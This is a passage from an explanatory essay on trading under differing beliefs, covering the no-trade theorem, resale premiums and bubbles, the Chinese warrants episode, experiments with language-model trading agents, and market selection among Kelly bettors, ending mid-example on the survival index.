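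Even when a bet exists, the size of the disagreement limits how much the agents can all expect to gain from it. Ana and Ben, with their firm 0.7 and 0.4, cannot both expect to gain more than about 27 per cent of the largest sum at stake. Hellman proves a similar limit for agents with private information, based on a measure of how far their beliefs are from having a common prior. As the agents learn more, that distance can shrink but never grow.

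### One round between Ana and Ben

We need a market to see how much Ana and Ben would trade, and at what price. A state claim, or Arrow security, is an asset that pays one unit if a named state occurs and nothing otherwise. A market is complete if agents can trade a claim on every state, which here means an A claim and a B claim. Holding one of each pays one unit for certain, so their prices add up to one if we ignore interest. Agents can build any other asset out of these claims. For example, an asset that pays 3 in state A and 1 in state B pays the same as three A claims and one B claim.

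Ana and Ben each start with 100 A claims and 100 B claims, so each has 100 units whatever happens. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that wealth w is worth ln(w) to them. Doubling their wealth adds the same amount of utility whether they are rich or poor, and they will never risk losing everything. If the A claim costs q, an agent who gives A probability p chooses a A claims and b B claims to maximise

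p × ln(a) + (1−p) × ln(b), subject to q × a + (1−q) × b = 100

Each agent does best by spending a fraction p of their wealth on A claims and the rest on B claims, whatever the price. Ana therefore spends 70 units on A claims and Ben spends 40. Together they spend 110 units on 200 A claims, so an A claim costs 0.55 and a B claim costs 0.45.

In general, the price equals the mean of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth. If Ana owned three quarters of the wealth, the price would be 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.625.

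| | A claims | B claims | Expected wealth by own beliefs | Expected wealth at the true chance of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 127.3 | 66.7 | 109.1 | 103.0 |
| Ben | 72.7 | 133.3 | 109.1 | 97.0 |

To get there, Ana gives Ben 33.3 B claims for 27.3 A claims. Her share of total wealth rises from 0.5 to 0.64 if A occurs and falls to 0.33 if B occurs. If they traded again, this new share would change the price.

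Each expects to gain 9.1 units, although there are only 200 units to share in either state. Allowing for the risk, Ana thinks the trade is as good as a certain gain of 4.8 units, and Ben thinks it is as good as one of 4.6. (Whether two such gains add up to a benefit for the pair is a harder question.)

They stop trading at this point because each additional A claim is worth less to Ana the more she holds. Once she holds 127.3 claims, she and Ben both value a tiny amount more at exactly 0.55 units of certain wealth per claim. The allocation is then Pareto optimal, even though they still disagree about A.

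### What makes news a reason to trade

Suppose a gauge gives a public reading after this trade, but before the state is known. Ana and Ben both think the reading is three times as likely if the state is going to be A as if it isn't. Her probability of A rises from 0.7 to 0.875, his rises from 0.4 to 0.667, and the price of an A claim rises to 0.786. They still don't trade. At the new price, Ana's claims are worth 114.3 units in total. Her A claims account for 100 of those units, or 87.5 per cent, which is already the fraction she wants.

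Milgrom and Stokey prove that this holds generally for risk-averse traders who start from a Pareto-optimal position. Public news leads to no further trade if and only if all the traders assign it the same likelihood ratio for every pair of outcomes. Agents therefore have a reason to trade once if their priors about the outcome differ, and can have a new reason with each announcement if they also model the news differently.

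The reading can lead to trade without changing the price. If Ana thinks it favours A and raises her probability of A to 0.8, while Ben thinks it favours B and lowers his to 0.3, the mean of their beliefs is still 0.55. Prices therefore stay the same, but Ana buys another 18.2 A claims and sells Ben 22.2 B claims.

In *Differences of Opinion Make a Horse Race*, Harris and Raviv (1993) model trading among people who start with the same beliefs and see the same news but interpret it differently. Their traders are indifferent to risk, so the group that values the share more holds all of it, and the share changes hands only when the other group comes to value it more. In a simple version, a share will pay 100 if a firm succeeds, and both groups start at even odds. One group thinks each piece of good news is four times as likely if the firm is going to succeed, and the other thinks it is 1.5 times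 as likely. Each group treats bad news as equally strong evidence that the firm will fail.

| News so far | Value to the first group | Value to the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 60 |
| Good, good | 94 | 69 |
| Good, good, bad | 80 | 60 |
| Good, good, bad, bad | 50 | 50 |
| Good, good, bad, bad, bad | 20 | 40 |

The first group buys the share after the first piece of news and keeps it through large changes in value. After the fifth piece, it sells its entire holding to the second group. This example leaves out what either group might pay for the chance to resell, which can push the price above both valuations. In Harris and Raviv's full model, trading volume is higher when the price changes more, and periods of high volume tend to follow one another.

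People can also trade when they agree about the present. *Model Disagreement and Economic Outlook* describes investors who agree about the current state of the economy but have different models of how it develops, so their forecasts differ. For instance, two investors might both think growth is weak now but disagree about how long weak growth usually lasts.

### Whether the trading dies out

Ana and Ben have a reason to trade when they interpret an announcement differently, but agents who can learn may come to interpret announcements the same way. In the 2008 draft of *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Beker and Espino study how long different priors can sustain trade in a complete market. The investors in their model are risk-averse and live forever, and the states are drawn independently with fixed probabilities. If all the investors know that the draws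 are independent and no one's prior rules out the true probabilities, the changes in their portfolios die out with probability one, even if their priors differ.

Ella and Finn, who learn the chance of A from different Beta priors, fit this description. Suppose they start with equal wealth, have logarithmic utility and receive the same income in either state. In the first round Ella gives A a chance of 0.5 and Finn gives it 0.8, so the price of an A claim is 0.65 and Finn increases his holding of A claims by 23 per cent. After 600 As in 1,000 rounds, he increases it by only 0.2 per cent.

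In a Pareto-optimal allocation, how investors divide consumption depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to everything that has happened so far. Their portfolios can't settle until this ratio does, so it isn't enough for their forecasts to converge. For Ella and Finn, the ratio settles at 0.806. Their initial disagreement permanently affects how wealth is divided, leaving Finn with about 45 per cent even though they now agree.

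Beker and Espino describe two ways for trade to continue. In the first, nobody learns the truth. For example, one investor is certain that the chance of an event is 0.4, another is certain that it is 0.6, and the true chance is 0.5. Their models are equally wrong, so the ratio never settles. In the second, someone doesn't know that the draws are independent. In one example, an investor makes perfect forecasts infinitely often but also makes mistakes infinitely often, though rarely, and portfolios never settle.

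Whether trading continues also depends on traders' attitudes to risk. Beker and Espino contrast their result with a model by Morris in which traders are indifferent to risk and cannot sell shares they don't own. Those traders also learn the truth, but the share keeps changing hands because whoever values it even slightly more wants all of it. For risk-averse investors in a complete market, different priors about a stable world can explain a burst of trading, but not permanent trading. Steady trade requires something more, such as misspecified models, a changing world or obstacles to trade.

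### Trading around earnings announcements

Trading in a company's shares surges when it announces its earnings. This could happen even if investors all interpreted the figures in the same way. In *Trading Volume and Price Reactions to Public Announcements* (Kim and Verrecchia, 1991), traders share an interpretation of the announcement, but some already have better private information than others. The better-informed traders revise their beliefs less than the rest, so the two groups trade with each other. In such a model, though, volume should accompany price changes. If an announcement contains no surprise, nobody revises their beliefs, so the price doesn't move and nobody has a reason to trade.

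In *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, Kandel and Pearson (1995) used this prediction to distinguish differences in models from differences in information. They compared trading volume with share returns around earnings announcements and found abnormally high volume even when the price hardly moved. Ana and Ben likewise traded while the price stayed at 0.55.

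Kandel and Pearson also looked at brokerage analysts' earnings forecasts. If two analysts take an announcement as evidence for the same figure, each new forecast should lie between that figure and the analyst's old forecast. The two forecasts should then never move in opposite directions away from each other or past each other. Kandel and Pearson concluded that the actual revisions seemed inconsistent with identical interpretations. Bamber, Barron and Stober, in *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, later used analysts' revisions of their annual forecasts after quarterly results to measure differing interpretations. This measure helped explain the trading that occurs when prices change little, as Kandel and Pearson had argued.

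Péter Kondor has proposed an explanation that works even if traders share the same model. In *The more we know, the less we agree*, traders interpret public news in the same way but have different private information, and some plan to sell soon. Those traders care less about what a share is worth than about what the next buyer will think it is worth, and a public announcement can make them disagree more about what that buyer will think. A later test of this explanation, also called *The More We Know, the Less We Agree*, finds supporting evidence in data on institutional shareholdings. Trading volume rises more after earnings announcements when more of the investors are short-term. The result also holds in a test that uses the yearly reshuffling of companies between two Russell share indices, which changes who owns a company's shares for reasons that have little to do with its news.

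Disagreement doesn't explain most of the volume either. *Rethinking Determinants of Trading Volume at Earnings Announcements* finds that volume is closely associated with analysts' revisions in the direction of the news, and only moderately with measures of diverging beliefs, mainly when the news is bad or neutral. Differences in the quality of private information before the announcement, which drive trade in Kim and Verrecchia's model, do not significantly explain volume. Trading at unchanged prices is good evidence against the simplest common-model account, but it doesn't show how much of the rest of the volume comes from different models.

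### Investors who state their method

Prices and volumes reveal beliefs only indirectly. In *Why Don't We Agree?*, Cookson and Niessner (2020) used data from StockTwits, a social network where investors label their posts about a share as bullish or bearish. Investors also describe their general approach in their profiles, such as studying a company's finances, studying price charts or following trends. They treated disagreement between investors with different approaches as a sign of different models, and disagreement among investors with the same approach as a sign of different information.

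The investors' labels matched their behavior. Those who said they followed company fundamentals wrote about earnings, and those who said they followed charts wrote about charts. Earnings news mainly changed the opinions of the first group, and chart signals mainly changed those of the second.

About half of all disagreement was between groups (54 per cent in Cookson and Niessner's June 2016 draft and 47.7 per cent in their November 2016 draft). But disagreement within groups was more strongly linked to trading. A rise of one standard deviation in it went with four times as much extra volume as the same rise in disagreement between groups. (Bhasin's (2020) summary of the article gives a range of 2.5 to 4 times.) The difference remained when Cookson and Niessner counted only opinions posted before the market opened, so it doesn't simply reflect people commenting on the day's trading. In *Investor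 Disagreement* (2023), they report that disagreement and volume stayed strongly related in new data up to 2021.

The division between models and information is rough. Two investors who both study company accounts may interpret the same profit figure differently, and chartists and fundamentalists look at different facts as well as reason differently about them. Models could therefore account for more or less than half of the disagreement.

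The finding about information is also puzzling because, under the no-trade theorem, private information alone gives nobody a reason to trade. Cookson and Niessner's explanation is that information spreads slowly from sophisticated investors to others. Among investors with the same approach, disagreement between experienced and inexperienced ones also predicts trading volume. Slow-spreading information can produce trade only if less informed investors accept offers without asking enough about why they are being made. Cookson, Fos and Niessner find in *Does Disagreement Facilitate Informed Trading?* that informed investors do buy and sell more easily when unsophisticated investors disagree more among themselves.

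Another way to isolate the effect of information is to change who can get it. The United States moved company filings onto a public electronic system, EDGAR, in stages, so some companies' filings became easy to obtain before others'. Chang, Hsiao and colleagues (2022) found in *Testing Disagreement Models* that investors disagreed less about a company once it joined the system. The change made facts easier to get but didn't teach investors a new way to interpret them, so at least part of their earlier disagreement must have come from differences in information.

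Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice*, take the opposite approach and study a surprising event that everyone learned about at once, the result of the 2016 US presidential election. They used financial records for millions of American households to compare likely Republican investors with likely Democratic ones, judging party by where they lived. After the election, likely Republicans moved more of their portfolios into shares, and into shares that rise and fall more with the market, while likely Democrats moved towards safe assets.

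Both groups knew who had won, so Meeuwis and colleagues attribute the difference to the models investors used to judge what the result meant for the economy. They used detailed controls to rule out other explanations, such as different attitudes to risk, exposure to the local economy or a need to protect future income. Most of the effect came from a small share of investors who made large changes. Republicans and Democrats also follow different news sources, so some of the apparent difference in models may come from what each group read about the new president's plans.

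## How resale pushes prices above every holder's own valuation

When Ana and Ben traded claims on A, the price reflected both their beliefs, because Ben could sell claims as freely as Ana could buy them. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced often can't sell so freely. An owner can sell, but anyone else has to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, ideally for less. Borrowed shares can be expensive or unavailable, and some governments ban short selling.

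Edward Miller explained in 1977 how such limits affect prices. Suppose a new company issues ten shares, and 100 investors are each willing to buy at most one. Their estimates of what a share is worth range evenly from 40 to 70. The ten most optimistic investors buy the shares at about 67, well above the average estimate of 55. Pessimists can only stay out of the market, so the price would be the same even if they thought the shares were worthless. If estimates later narrow to between 50 and 60, the price falls to 59, although the average is still 55. Miller thought this could explain why shares in newly listed companies tend to disappoint investors, since opinions differ most when a company has a short track record.

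In Miller's market, every buyer thinks the share is worth at least its price. Once investors consider what they could sell it for later, they can pay more than they think it is worth.

### What the right to resell is worth

In the earlier example based on Harris and Raviv's model, a share pays 100 if a firm succeeds. Two groups of investors start out thinking success and failure equally likely, but one group reacts more strongly to news. Suppose one piece of news is coming and nobody can sell short. Good news will raise the valuation of the group that reacts more strongly to 80 and the other group's to 60, while bad news will lower them to 20 and 40. The more optimistic group will then set the price, at 80 after good news or 40 after bad. Both groups think good and bad news equally likely, so the share is worth 60 to either of them today, though neither would pay more than 50 if they had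 to keep it.

Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, define investors as speculating when the right to resell a share makes them willing to pay more for it than they would if they had to hold it forever. This speculation can't happen if all investors have the same beliefs, if only one period remains, or if everyone can trade without limit in a complete market.

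Their model has several types of investor, all indifferent to risk and each rich enough to buy every share. Without a ban on short selling, such investors would make unlimited bets against each other. With the ban, whichever type values the share most buys all of it, and competition within that type pushes the price up to its valuation:

price today = β × the highest expected value, across types, of (next dividend + next price)

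Here β is the discount factor, the value today of one unit next period.

In their example, β is 0.75 and the share pays either one unit or nothing each period. Uma and Victor represent the two types. Both think the chance of a dividend depends only on whether the share paid one in the previous period, but they disagree about how.

| Last period | Uma's chance of a dividend next | Victor's chance of a dividend next |
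|---|---|---|
| No dividend | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Dividend | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Like Ana and Ben, Uma and Victor are certain of their models and never learn. If they had to keep the share forever, Uma would pay 1.33 after a period with no dividend and 1.22 after a dividend, while Victor would pay 1.45 and 1.91. Victor's valuation is higher in both cases, which might suggest that he would always hold the share at those prices.

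But Uma could then buy at 1.45 after a period with no dividend, wait for the first dividend, and sell to Victor for 1.91. She values this plan at 1.75, so the price after no dividend must be at least that. Victor can now plan to sell to her at 1.75 when the dividends stop, which raises what he will pay after a dividend to 2.03. That in turn makes Uma's plan more valuable, and so on. The process stops when both prices satisfy the rule above. Uma holds the share after no dividend, at price p₀, and Victor holds it after a dividend, at price p₁:

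p₀ = 0.75 × [1/2 × p₀ + 1/2 × (1 + p₁)]

p₁ = 0.75 × [1/4 × p₀ + 3/4 × (1 + p₁)]

The solution is p₀ = 24/13, or 1.85, and p₁ = 27/13, or 2.08. (Harrison and Kreps's article misprints the second as 2.04.) QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Bubbles* compares these prices with what each type would pay under other conditions:

| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Uma, if she must keep the share | 1.33 | 1.22 |
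| Victor, if he must keep the share | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| Market price | 1.85 | 2.08 |
| Uma, if she can resell | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| Victor, if he can resell | 1.69 | 2.08 |
| Price if the less optimistic type sets it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After no dividend, the price is 27 per cent above the higher of the two hold-forever values. Uma pays it because she expects a dividend soon and plans to sell the share to Victor when it comes, knowing that he will take it as a sign of more to follow. She thinks he will be wrong. The share changes hands every time the dividend starts or stops, so the model also predicts heavy trading. Anyone who bought at these prices and never sold would expect to lose money.

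The last row of the table applies when neither type can afford all the shares. The price must then fall far enough to attract whichever type values them less, and both types think the shares are worth more than they cost. Limits on borrowing therefore push prices down, while limits on short selling push them up. The economist José Scheinkman also concluded that a bubble can end when the supply of the asset outgrows the optimists' funds.

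Harrison and Kreps call it a "heroic" assumption that Uma and Victor agree exactly on the price that would follow each future event, even though they disagree about how likely the event is. Uma has to know how Victor will react to a dividend. The ban on short selling is also a strict assumption. Harrison and Kreps expected speculation to persist under a looser limit but to be harder to see, because pessimists would sell short until their positions became too risky.

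### Disagreement has to change direction

A premium can arise only if different traders are the most optimistic at different times, so Ana and Ben would not produce one, however long they traded. If a share paid one unit whenever A occurred, Ana would always expect more from it than Ben would, so she would hold every share and the price would equal her own valuation.

Werner (2017), in *Speculative Bubbles, Heterogeneous Beliefs, and Learning*, gives a general condition for this, which he calls valuation switching. It holds if no investor's hold-forever value is sure to remain the highest from now on. The investor with the highest hold-forever value today may then value the share less than another investor does at some later date. The price at that date can't be lower than the other investor's valuation, so the first investor could sell the share for more than it would be worth to her to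 keep. This chance to resell makes the share worth more to her today, so today's price must be higher than her hold-forever value.

Valuation switching guarantees a premium but isn't necessary for one. In Harrison and Kreps's example, Victor's hold-forever value is always higher than Uma's, yet there is a premium because Uma is sometimes more optimistic about the next period. Werner also shows that any premium must exist from the first day of trading, although it can end later. If investors think a premium is possible in the future, they will pay for that chance today.

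### Investors who learn

Uma and Victor disagree forever because neither learns from the dividends. In *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, Morris (1995) instead studies investors who start with different priors about a fixed, unknown chance of a dividend and update by Bayes' rule. Ella, who has a flat prior, and Walt, who has a Beta(0.5,0.5) prior, could be two such investors.

Walt and Ella both start by giving a dividend a chance of one half. Walt gives his prior less weight relative to the data, so after one dividend he thinks the chance of another is 3/4, while Ella thinks it is 2/3. If the first period brings no dividend, he says 1/4 and she says 1/3. Suppose the share lasts only two periods and interest is zero. Each would pay 1 to hold it for both periods. But after the first period, the right to the second dividend will sell to Walt for 3/4 if there was a dividend and to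 Ella for 1/3 if there wasn't. That averages 0.54, so the share costs 1.04 today.

When the share pays forever, there are many more chances to resell. QuantEcon calculates an initial premium of 8.85 per cent at an interest rate of 5 per cent, close to Morris's figure of 8 per cent. At an interest rate of 33 per cent, the initial premium is 6.6 per cent, because investors care less about distant resales. The premium shrinks as evidence accumulates and the investors' forecasts converge, but it never reaches zero, because a run of dividends could always reverse Ella's and Walt's positions.

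With some other priors, there is no premium. An investor with a Beta(2,1) prior is more optimistic than one with a Beta(1,2) prior after every possible history, so the price always equals the first investor's valuation. In general, someone with a Beta(a, b) prior is a permanent optimist if no one else has a higher a or a lower b. Starting out more optimistic is not enough. Finn, with his Beta(8,2) prior, starts out far more optimistic than Ella, but after seven dividends in a row his forecast is 0.882 and hers is 0.889. A share that they could both buy would therefore cost more than even Finn thought it was worth.

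Werner proves that the premium eventually vanishes if every prior is consistent, meaning that beliefs settle on the true chance as investors learn, and no investor rules out anything that another thinks possible. If the investors' models are misspecified, the premium can last.

Morris uses his model to support Miller's explanation of new listings. He cites research by Jay Ritter, which found that newly listed companies did worse than the market by an average of 17 per cent over three years. The shortfall was 34 per cent for companies less than a year old and 4 per cent for those more than twenty years old, which fits the idea that investors disagree less about companies with longer records. Miller's argument predicts the same pattern without any resale premium, so these figures can't show that resale matters. Morris says that the overpricing is "not especially robust", because real investors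 also face limits on borrowing.

### Overconfidence, volume and volatility

The premium fades in Morris's model, so the model doesn't explain manias in established markets well. In 2003, Scheinkman and Wei Xiong proposed a model in which disagreement keeps returning. Two groups see the same signals about a company, but each group overestimates the accuracy of a different signal. The company's prospects keep changing, so new signals always matter, and neither group ever learns that it is overconfident.

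Suppose two reports come out together about the firm that may pay 100. Each group treats its favourite report as strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the other report as weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.5. If the reports conflict, one group values the share at 73 and the other at 27, so it sells for 73 whichever report was favourable. Each group expects a conflict with probability 0.44. The price before the reports is therefore 60, although both groups think the share is worth 50. If the groups were more overconfident and used a ratio of 9 for their favourite report, the price would be 65 and would move further when the reports arrived.

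Overconfidence thus raises the premium, price volatility and trading volume together. Researchers can seldom observe beliefs, but they can test Scheinkman and Xiong's model by measuring volume and volatility. The model also implies that a small tax on trading would greatly reduce speculation but do little to lower prices.

The weak point is the assumption that people never discover their overconfidence. It may be reasonable for investors who trade occasionally and get ambiguous feedback, but it is less reasonable for professionals whose employers track their results.

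### What "bubble" means

Economists often call the premium in these models a bubble, but the word has other meanings. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), on whether AI investment has become a bubble, distinguishes several. One is a price above any plausible estimate of the asset's future earnings. Another is a "rational bubble", a part of the price that grows only because investors expect it to keep growing.

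A rational bubble can exist without disagreement among investors. In Harrison and Kreps's example, suppose both prices are raised by 0.10 today, 0.13 next period, and a third more each period after that. Every price still satisfies their rule, because the expected growth in the added amount exactly compensates investors for waiting. Harrison and Kreps compare the added amount to a Ponzi scheme and set it aside. Such a bubble requires an endless future, whereas a resale premium can exist in an asset that lasts two periods.

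A resale premium also doesn't mean that the asset is overpriced. Suppose the true chance of a dividend is 1/2 after no dividend, as Uma thinks, and 3/4 after a dividend, as Victor thinks. Someone who knew this would pay 1.85 after no dividend and 2.08 after a dividend to hold the share forever. These are the market prices, so the market would be right even though everyone in it would think the price too high. The objection to the word "bubble" is therefore fair, because the models explain why a price exceeds the holders' own valuations, not whether it exceeds the asset's true value.

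### The Chinese warrants

Testing the theory is difficult because researchers rarely know what an asset is worth. Xiong and Yu (2009), in *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*, found an exception. A put warrant gives its owner the right to sell a share to the company at a fixed price before a certain date. Chinese companies issued such warrants from 2005. Share prices then rose so much that the right to sell at the old prices became worthless, but investors kept trading the warrants. The law banned short selling, and companies could not easily issue more warrants.

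The warrant on shares in WuLiangYe, a liquor producer, was clearly overpriced. On 7 March 2008, 18 days before the warrant expired, the share stood at 50.61 yuan. Chinese shares could fall by at most 10 per cent a day, so the share price could not drop below 7.60 yuan by expiry. The warrant gave the right to sell a share at 7.89 yuan, so it could pay at most 0.29 yuan, but it traded at 0.54. The previous June it had closed at 8.15 yuan, more than it could have paid even if the share had become worthless.

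Xiong and Yu studied 16 warrants during periods when a standard formula valued them at practically zero. These periods lasted 54 trading days on average, and the average price during them was 1.00 yuan. Turnover averaged 291 per cent a day, so each warrant changed hands about three times daily. Turnover reached 1,235 per cent on the last day of trading.

Xiong and Yu could rule out several other explanations for the bubble. The warrants' prices barely moved with the underlying shares, so the warrants were useless as insurance against a fall in those shares. Large losses were more common than large gains, unlike in a lottery. And a rational bubble can't exist in an asset with a known end date. The resale theory fitted better, because prices drifted down as the remaining chances to resell ran out, and they were higher when turnover and volatility were higher and when fewer warrants were in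 circulation. The published article (Xiong and Yu, 2011) attributes the bubble to short-sale limits and differing beliefs together.

It is less clear what the investors disagreed about. If they had all known that the warrants would expire worthless, and that the others knew it too, the Harrison–Kreps price would have been zero. For the price to be above zero, some investors had to misunderstand the warrants or believe that others did. Xiong and Yu think that many buyers did not understand the warrants and that better-informed traders bought them to resell to those buyers.

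In *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*, a later study with the same main title, Pearson, Yang and Zhang (2019) found support for a different account in brokerage records of 5.7 million trades by 81,811 investors. They trace the start of the bubble to 30 May 2007, when the government tripled the tax on share trades but left warrants exempt. Warrants rose by an average of 57.6 per cent that day. Investors who had made money on earlier warrant trades were more likely to buy again, which raised prices and drew in more buyers.

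When Pearson and colleagues added their estimates of this feedback buying to Xiong and Yu's analysis, prices no longer rose significantly with turnover or volatility. This removes much of the statistical support for Scheinkman and Xiong's version of the theory. The typical investor must still have bought to resell, since they held a warrant for only an hour, but the hope of a higher price seems to have come more from recent gains than from different opinions about value. *Winners, Losers, and Regulators in a Derivatives Market Bubble* (2020) adds that unskilled investors chased rising prices and bought worthless warrants close to expiry, while sophisticated investors did the opposite.

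### Markets of language models

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran laboratory markets with language models and with people, fixing a share's value and telling every trader how to calculate it. Cash earned 5 per cent a round, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. After 30 rounds the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout.

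In the single-model markets, 20 copies of one language model traded with each other. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, prices typically stayed within one unit of 14. With Grok-2, there was a small boom and crash. With GPT-3.5, prices rose steadily and missed 14 by about 5 units. The average price in 19 human markets missed 14 by about 21 units. When six different language models traded together, one market in three formed a bubble.

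Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 language models with a similar asset and banned short selling and borrowing. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 70B missed by more than 10 units. The newer Llama 3.3 70B was also nearly perfect, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. Trading was heavier when the agents' price forecasts differed more, as in models of disagreement. But the agents all knew the same facts about dividends, and in most of these markets they were copies of one another. Their forecasts went wrong because they expected recent price rises to continue, especially over longer horizons. Bubbles were smaller when instructions discouraged such biases and larger when instructions encouraged them.

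The clearest evidence that bubbles can form without the Harrison–Kreps mechanism comes from a market in which nobody trades. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, asked six agents to forecast the price of an asset worth 60 and set the actual price by a formula:

price = (average forecast for next period + 3) / 1.05

An average forecast of 70 produces a price of 69.5, so an optimistic forecast largely comes true. The formula weights all forecasts equally, so the most optimistic agent has no extra influence. Even so, five of the 15 language models tested formed bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods. With three other models, prices stayed at or near 60. Most of the bubbles grew faster than a rational bubble would, because the agents extrapolated rising prices at an increasing rate. Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles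 when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

Differences between agents still mattered. A market of six different language models formed bubbles in about half of 50 runs, though only two of the models formed bubbles on their own. Gemini-3-Flash always forecast 60 among copies of itself, but among five copies of Qwen3-14B it soon began to predict the others' forecasts. It earned more than the Qwen agents and made prices more volatile. Like Uma, it now responded to what others would do with the price rather than to what the asset was worth.

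These bubbles therefore came mainly from traders extrapolating prices, and different beliefs about dividends played no part. Experiments have given mixed results on whether language models steady a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices came closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), which used a simpler kind of auction, markets of language models approached the competitive price less well than markets of people. To test Harrison and Kreps's theory directly, researchers could give agents conflicting beliefs about when dividends are likely, as Uma and Victor have, and compare prices with and without short selling.

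## Which traders gain wealth, and what the price then predicts

In Harrison and Kreps's model, Uma and Victor can each afford every share, so their past gains and losses don't affect prices. Most traders, however, can bet only what they have left. In the early 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition drives out firms that make bad decisions. Applied to asset markets, the argument is that traders with poor forecasts lose money to traders with better ones, so prices come to reflect the better forecasts. Economists call this shift of wealth market selection.

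A price can also become accurate because traders' opposite errors average out, or because traders learn from the price itself (Blume and Easley, 2006, *The Market Organism*). Selection can interfere with the averaging, because a trader who has lost nearly everything hardly affects the average.

### Wealth shares as posterior probabilities

Ana and Ben can show how selection works if they trade in every round and carry their winnings forward. They have logarithmic utility, so Ana always spends 70 per cent of her wealth on A claims and Ben spends 40 per cent of his. If an A claim costs q and A occurs, Ana ends the round with 0.7/q times her previous wealth and Ben with 0.4/q times his. If B occurs, the factors are 0.3/(1−q) and 0.6/(1−q). The price cancels when we divide one trader's wealth by the other's:

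new wealth ratio = old wealth ratio × likelihood ratio

Each A multiplies Ana's wealth relative to Ben's by 1.75, and each B halves it. Cleo starts by giving Ana's and Ben's models an even chance, then updates her odds by the same factors. If Ana and Ben start with equal wealth, Ana's share of the total always equals Cleo's probability that Ana is right. The price is the wealth-weighted mean of the two traders' beliefs, so it always equals Cleo's Bayesian forecast, even though neither trader learns.

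| Rounds | As | Ana's wealth divided by Ben's | Ana's share | Price of an A claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.593 |
| 20 | 12 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.629 |
| 50 | 30 | 18.6 | 0.95 | 0.685 |
| 100 | 60 | 348 | 0.997 | 0.699 |

Luck can delay this. There is about an 18 per cent chance that A occurs in 55 or fewer of the first 100 rounds, in which case Ben is richer at that point. After 1,000 rounds, the chance that he is richer is about 0.1 per cent.

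A trader's survival depends on the growth rate of their wealth, not on their expected return. Someone who spent everything on A claims at a price of 0.55 would expect to gain 9 per cent per round, more than Ana does, but would lose everything the first time B occurred. Their chance of lasting ten rounds is about 0.6 per cent. Traders with logarithmic utility maximise the expected growth rate of their wealth, which gamblers call the Kelly criterion.

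### Why the price can move away from the truth

The price in the table starts 0.05 below the true chance of A, which is 0.6. It passes the true chance after about a dozen rounds and ends up 0.1 above it. Ana's model is less wrong than Ben's, so she takes almost all the wealth, and the price then reflects only her error.

If Ana had two thirds of the wealth and Ben one third, the price would be exactly right. Trading would change those shares, because bets at a correct price still hurt a trader whose beliefs are wrong. Suppose Xenia, a very rich trader, knows the true chance and keeps the price close to 0.6. Each A then raises Ana's wealth by a sixth and each B lowers it by a quarter, so on average she breaks even on each bet. But her gains and losses compound, and after six As and four Bs she has 80 per cent of her starting wealth. Ben, who makes larger mistaken bets, has 44 per cent of his.

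An accurate average belief also makes no one richer unless a trader holds it. A trader who was certain that the probability was 0.55 would lose only 0.005 of log-likelihood per round relative to the truth, compared with Ana's 0.023, and would eventually drive her out of the market.

In one case in QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a fair coin toss each period decides which of two agents' distributions generates the outcome, so the true distribution is an equal mixture of their beliefs. The agents start with equal shares, which makes the initial prices exactly right. After 100 periods, the agent whose beliefs are closer to the mixture holds an average share of 92 per cent across 10,000 simulations, and prices have become less accurate.

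If two traders' models are equally wrong, as in Beker and Espino's example, neither permanently takes all the wealth. Each holds nearly all of it at some times and almost none at others, so the price keeps moving between their beliefs. More complicated ties can eliminate a trader. Blume and Easley prove that when there are four or more possible states, a trader whose beliefs lie strictly between those of equally fit rivals sees their share of wealth shrink to zero. Such a trader does well only while every state occurs about as often as expected. With so many states, random departures from the expected frequencies eventually grow too large, and any large departure favours one of the rivals.

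### Stubborn traders, accurate prices

Selection gives better results when the traders' beliefs cover a wide range. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) simulated a market of 100 traders who started with equal wealth. Each was certain that the event had a particular chance of occurring, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The true chance was 0.5. The price closely followed the observed frequency of the event. After the event had occurred in ten of fifteen rounds, the distribution of wealth across beliefs matched Beta(11,6), which would be Ella's posterior after the same evidence.

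They also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the outcomes arise. Suppose we score each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so that lower totals are better. After any number of rounds, the price's total exceeds any given trader's total by at most

ln(1/w)

where w is the share of wealth with which that trader started. The proof is short. A trader's final share equals w multiplied by the exponential of the price's total minus the trader's total, and no share can exceed one. For Ana and Ben the limit is ln 2, or 0.69, over the whole sequence. For any of 100 equally rich traders it is 4.6. Someone who follows the price therefore does almost as well in the long run as someone who knew from the start which trader to follow. The guarantee compares the price only with the individual traders, which is why it allows the price to settle at Ana's 0.7.

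### Patience against accuracy

Ana and Ben have so far reinvested everything. Traders who also consume can lose their share of wealth by spending too much, even if they forecast well. A trader with logarithmic utility saves a fraction of wealth equal to their discount factor. The measure that combines saving and forecasting is the survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy from the truth

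In a complete market with bounded total resources, a trader's share of wealth shrinks toward zero if another trader has a higher index. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.90 and Ben's is 0.96.

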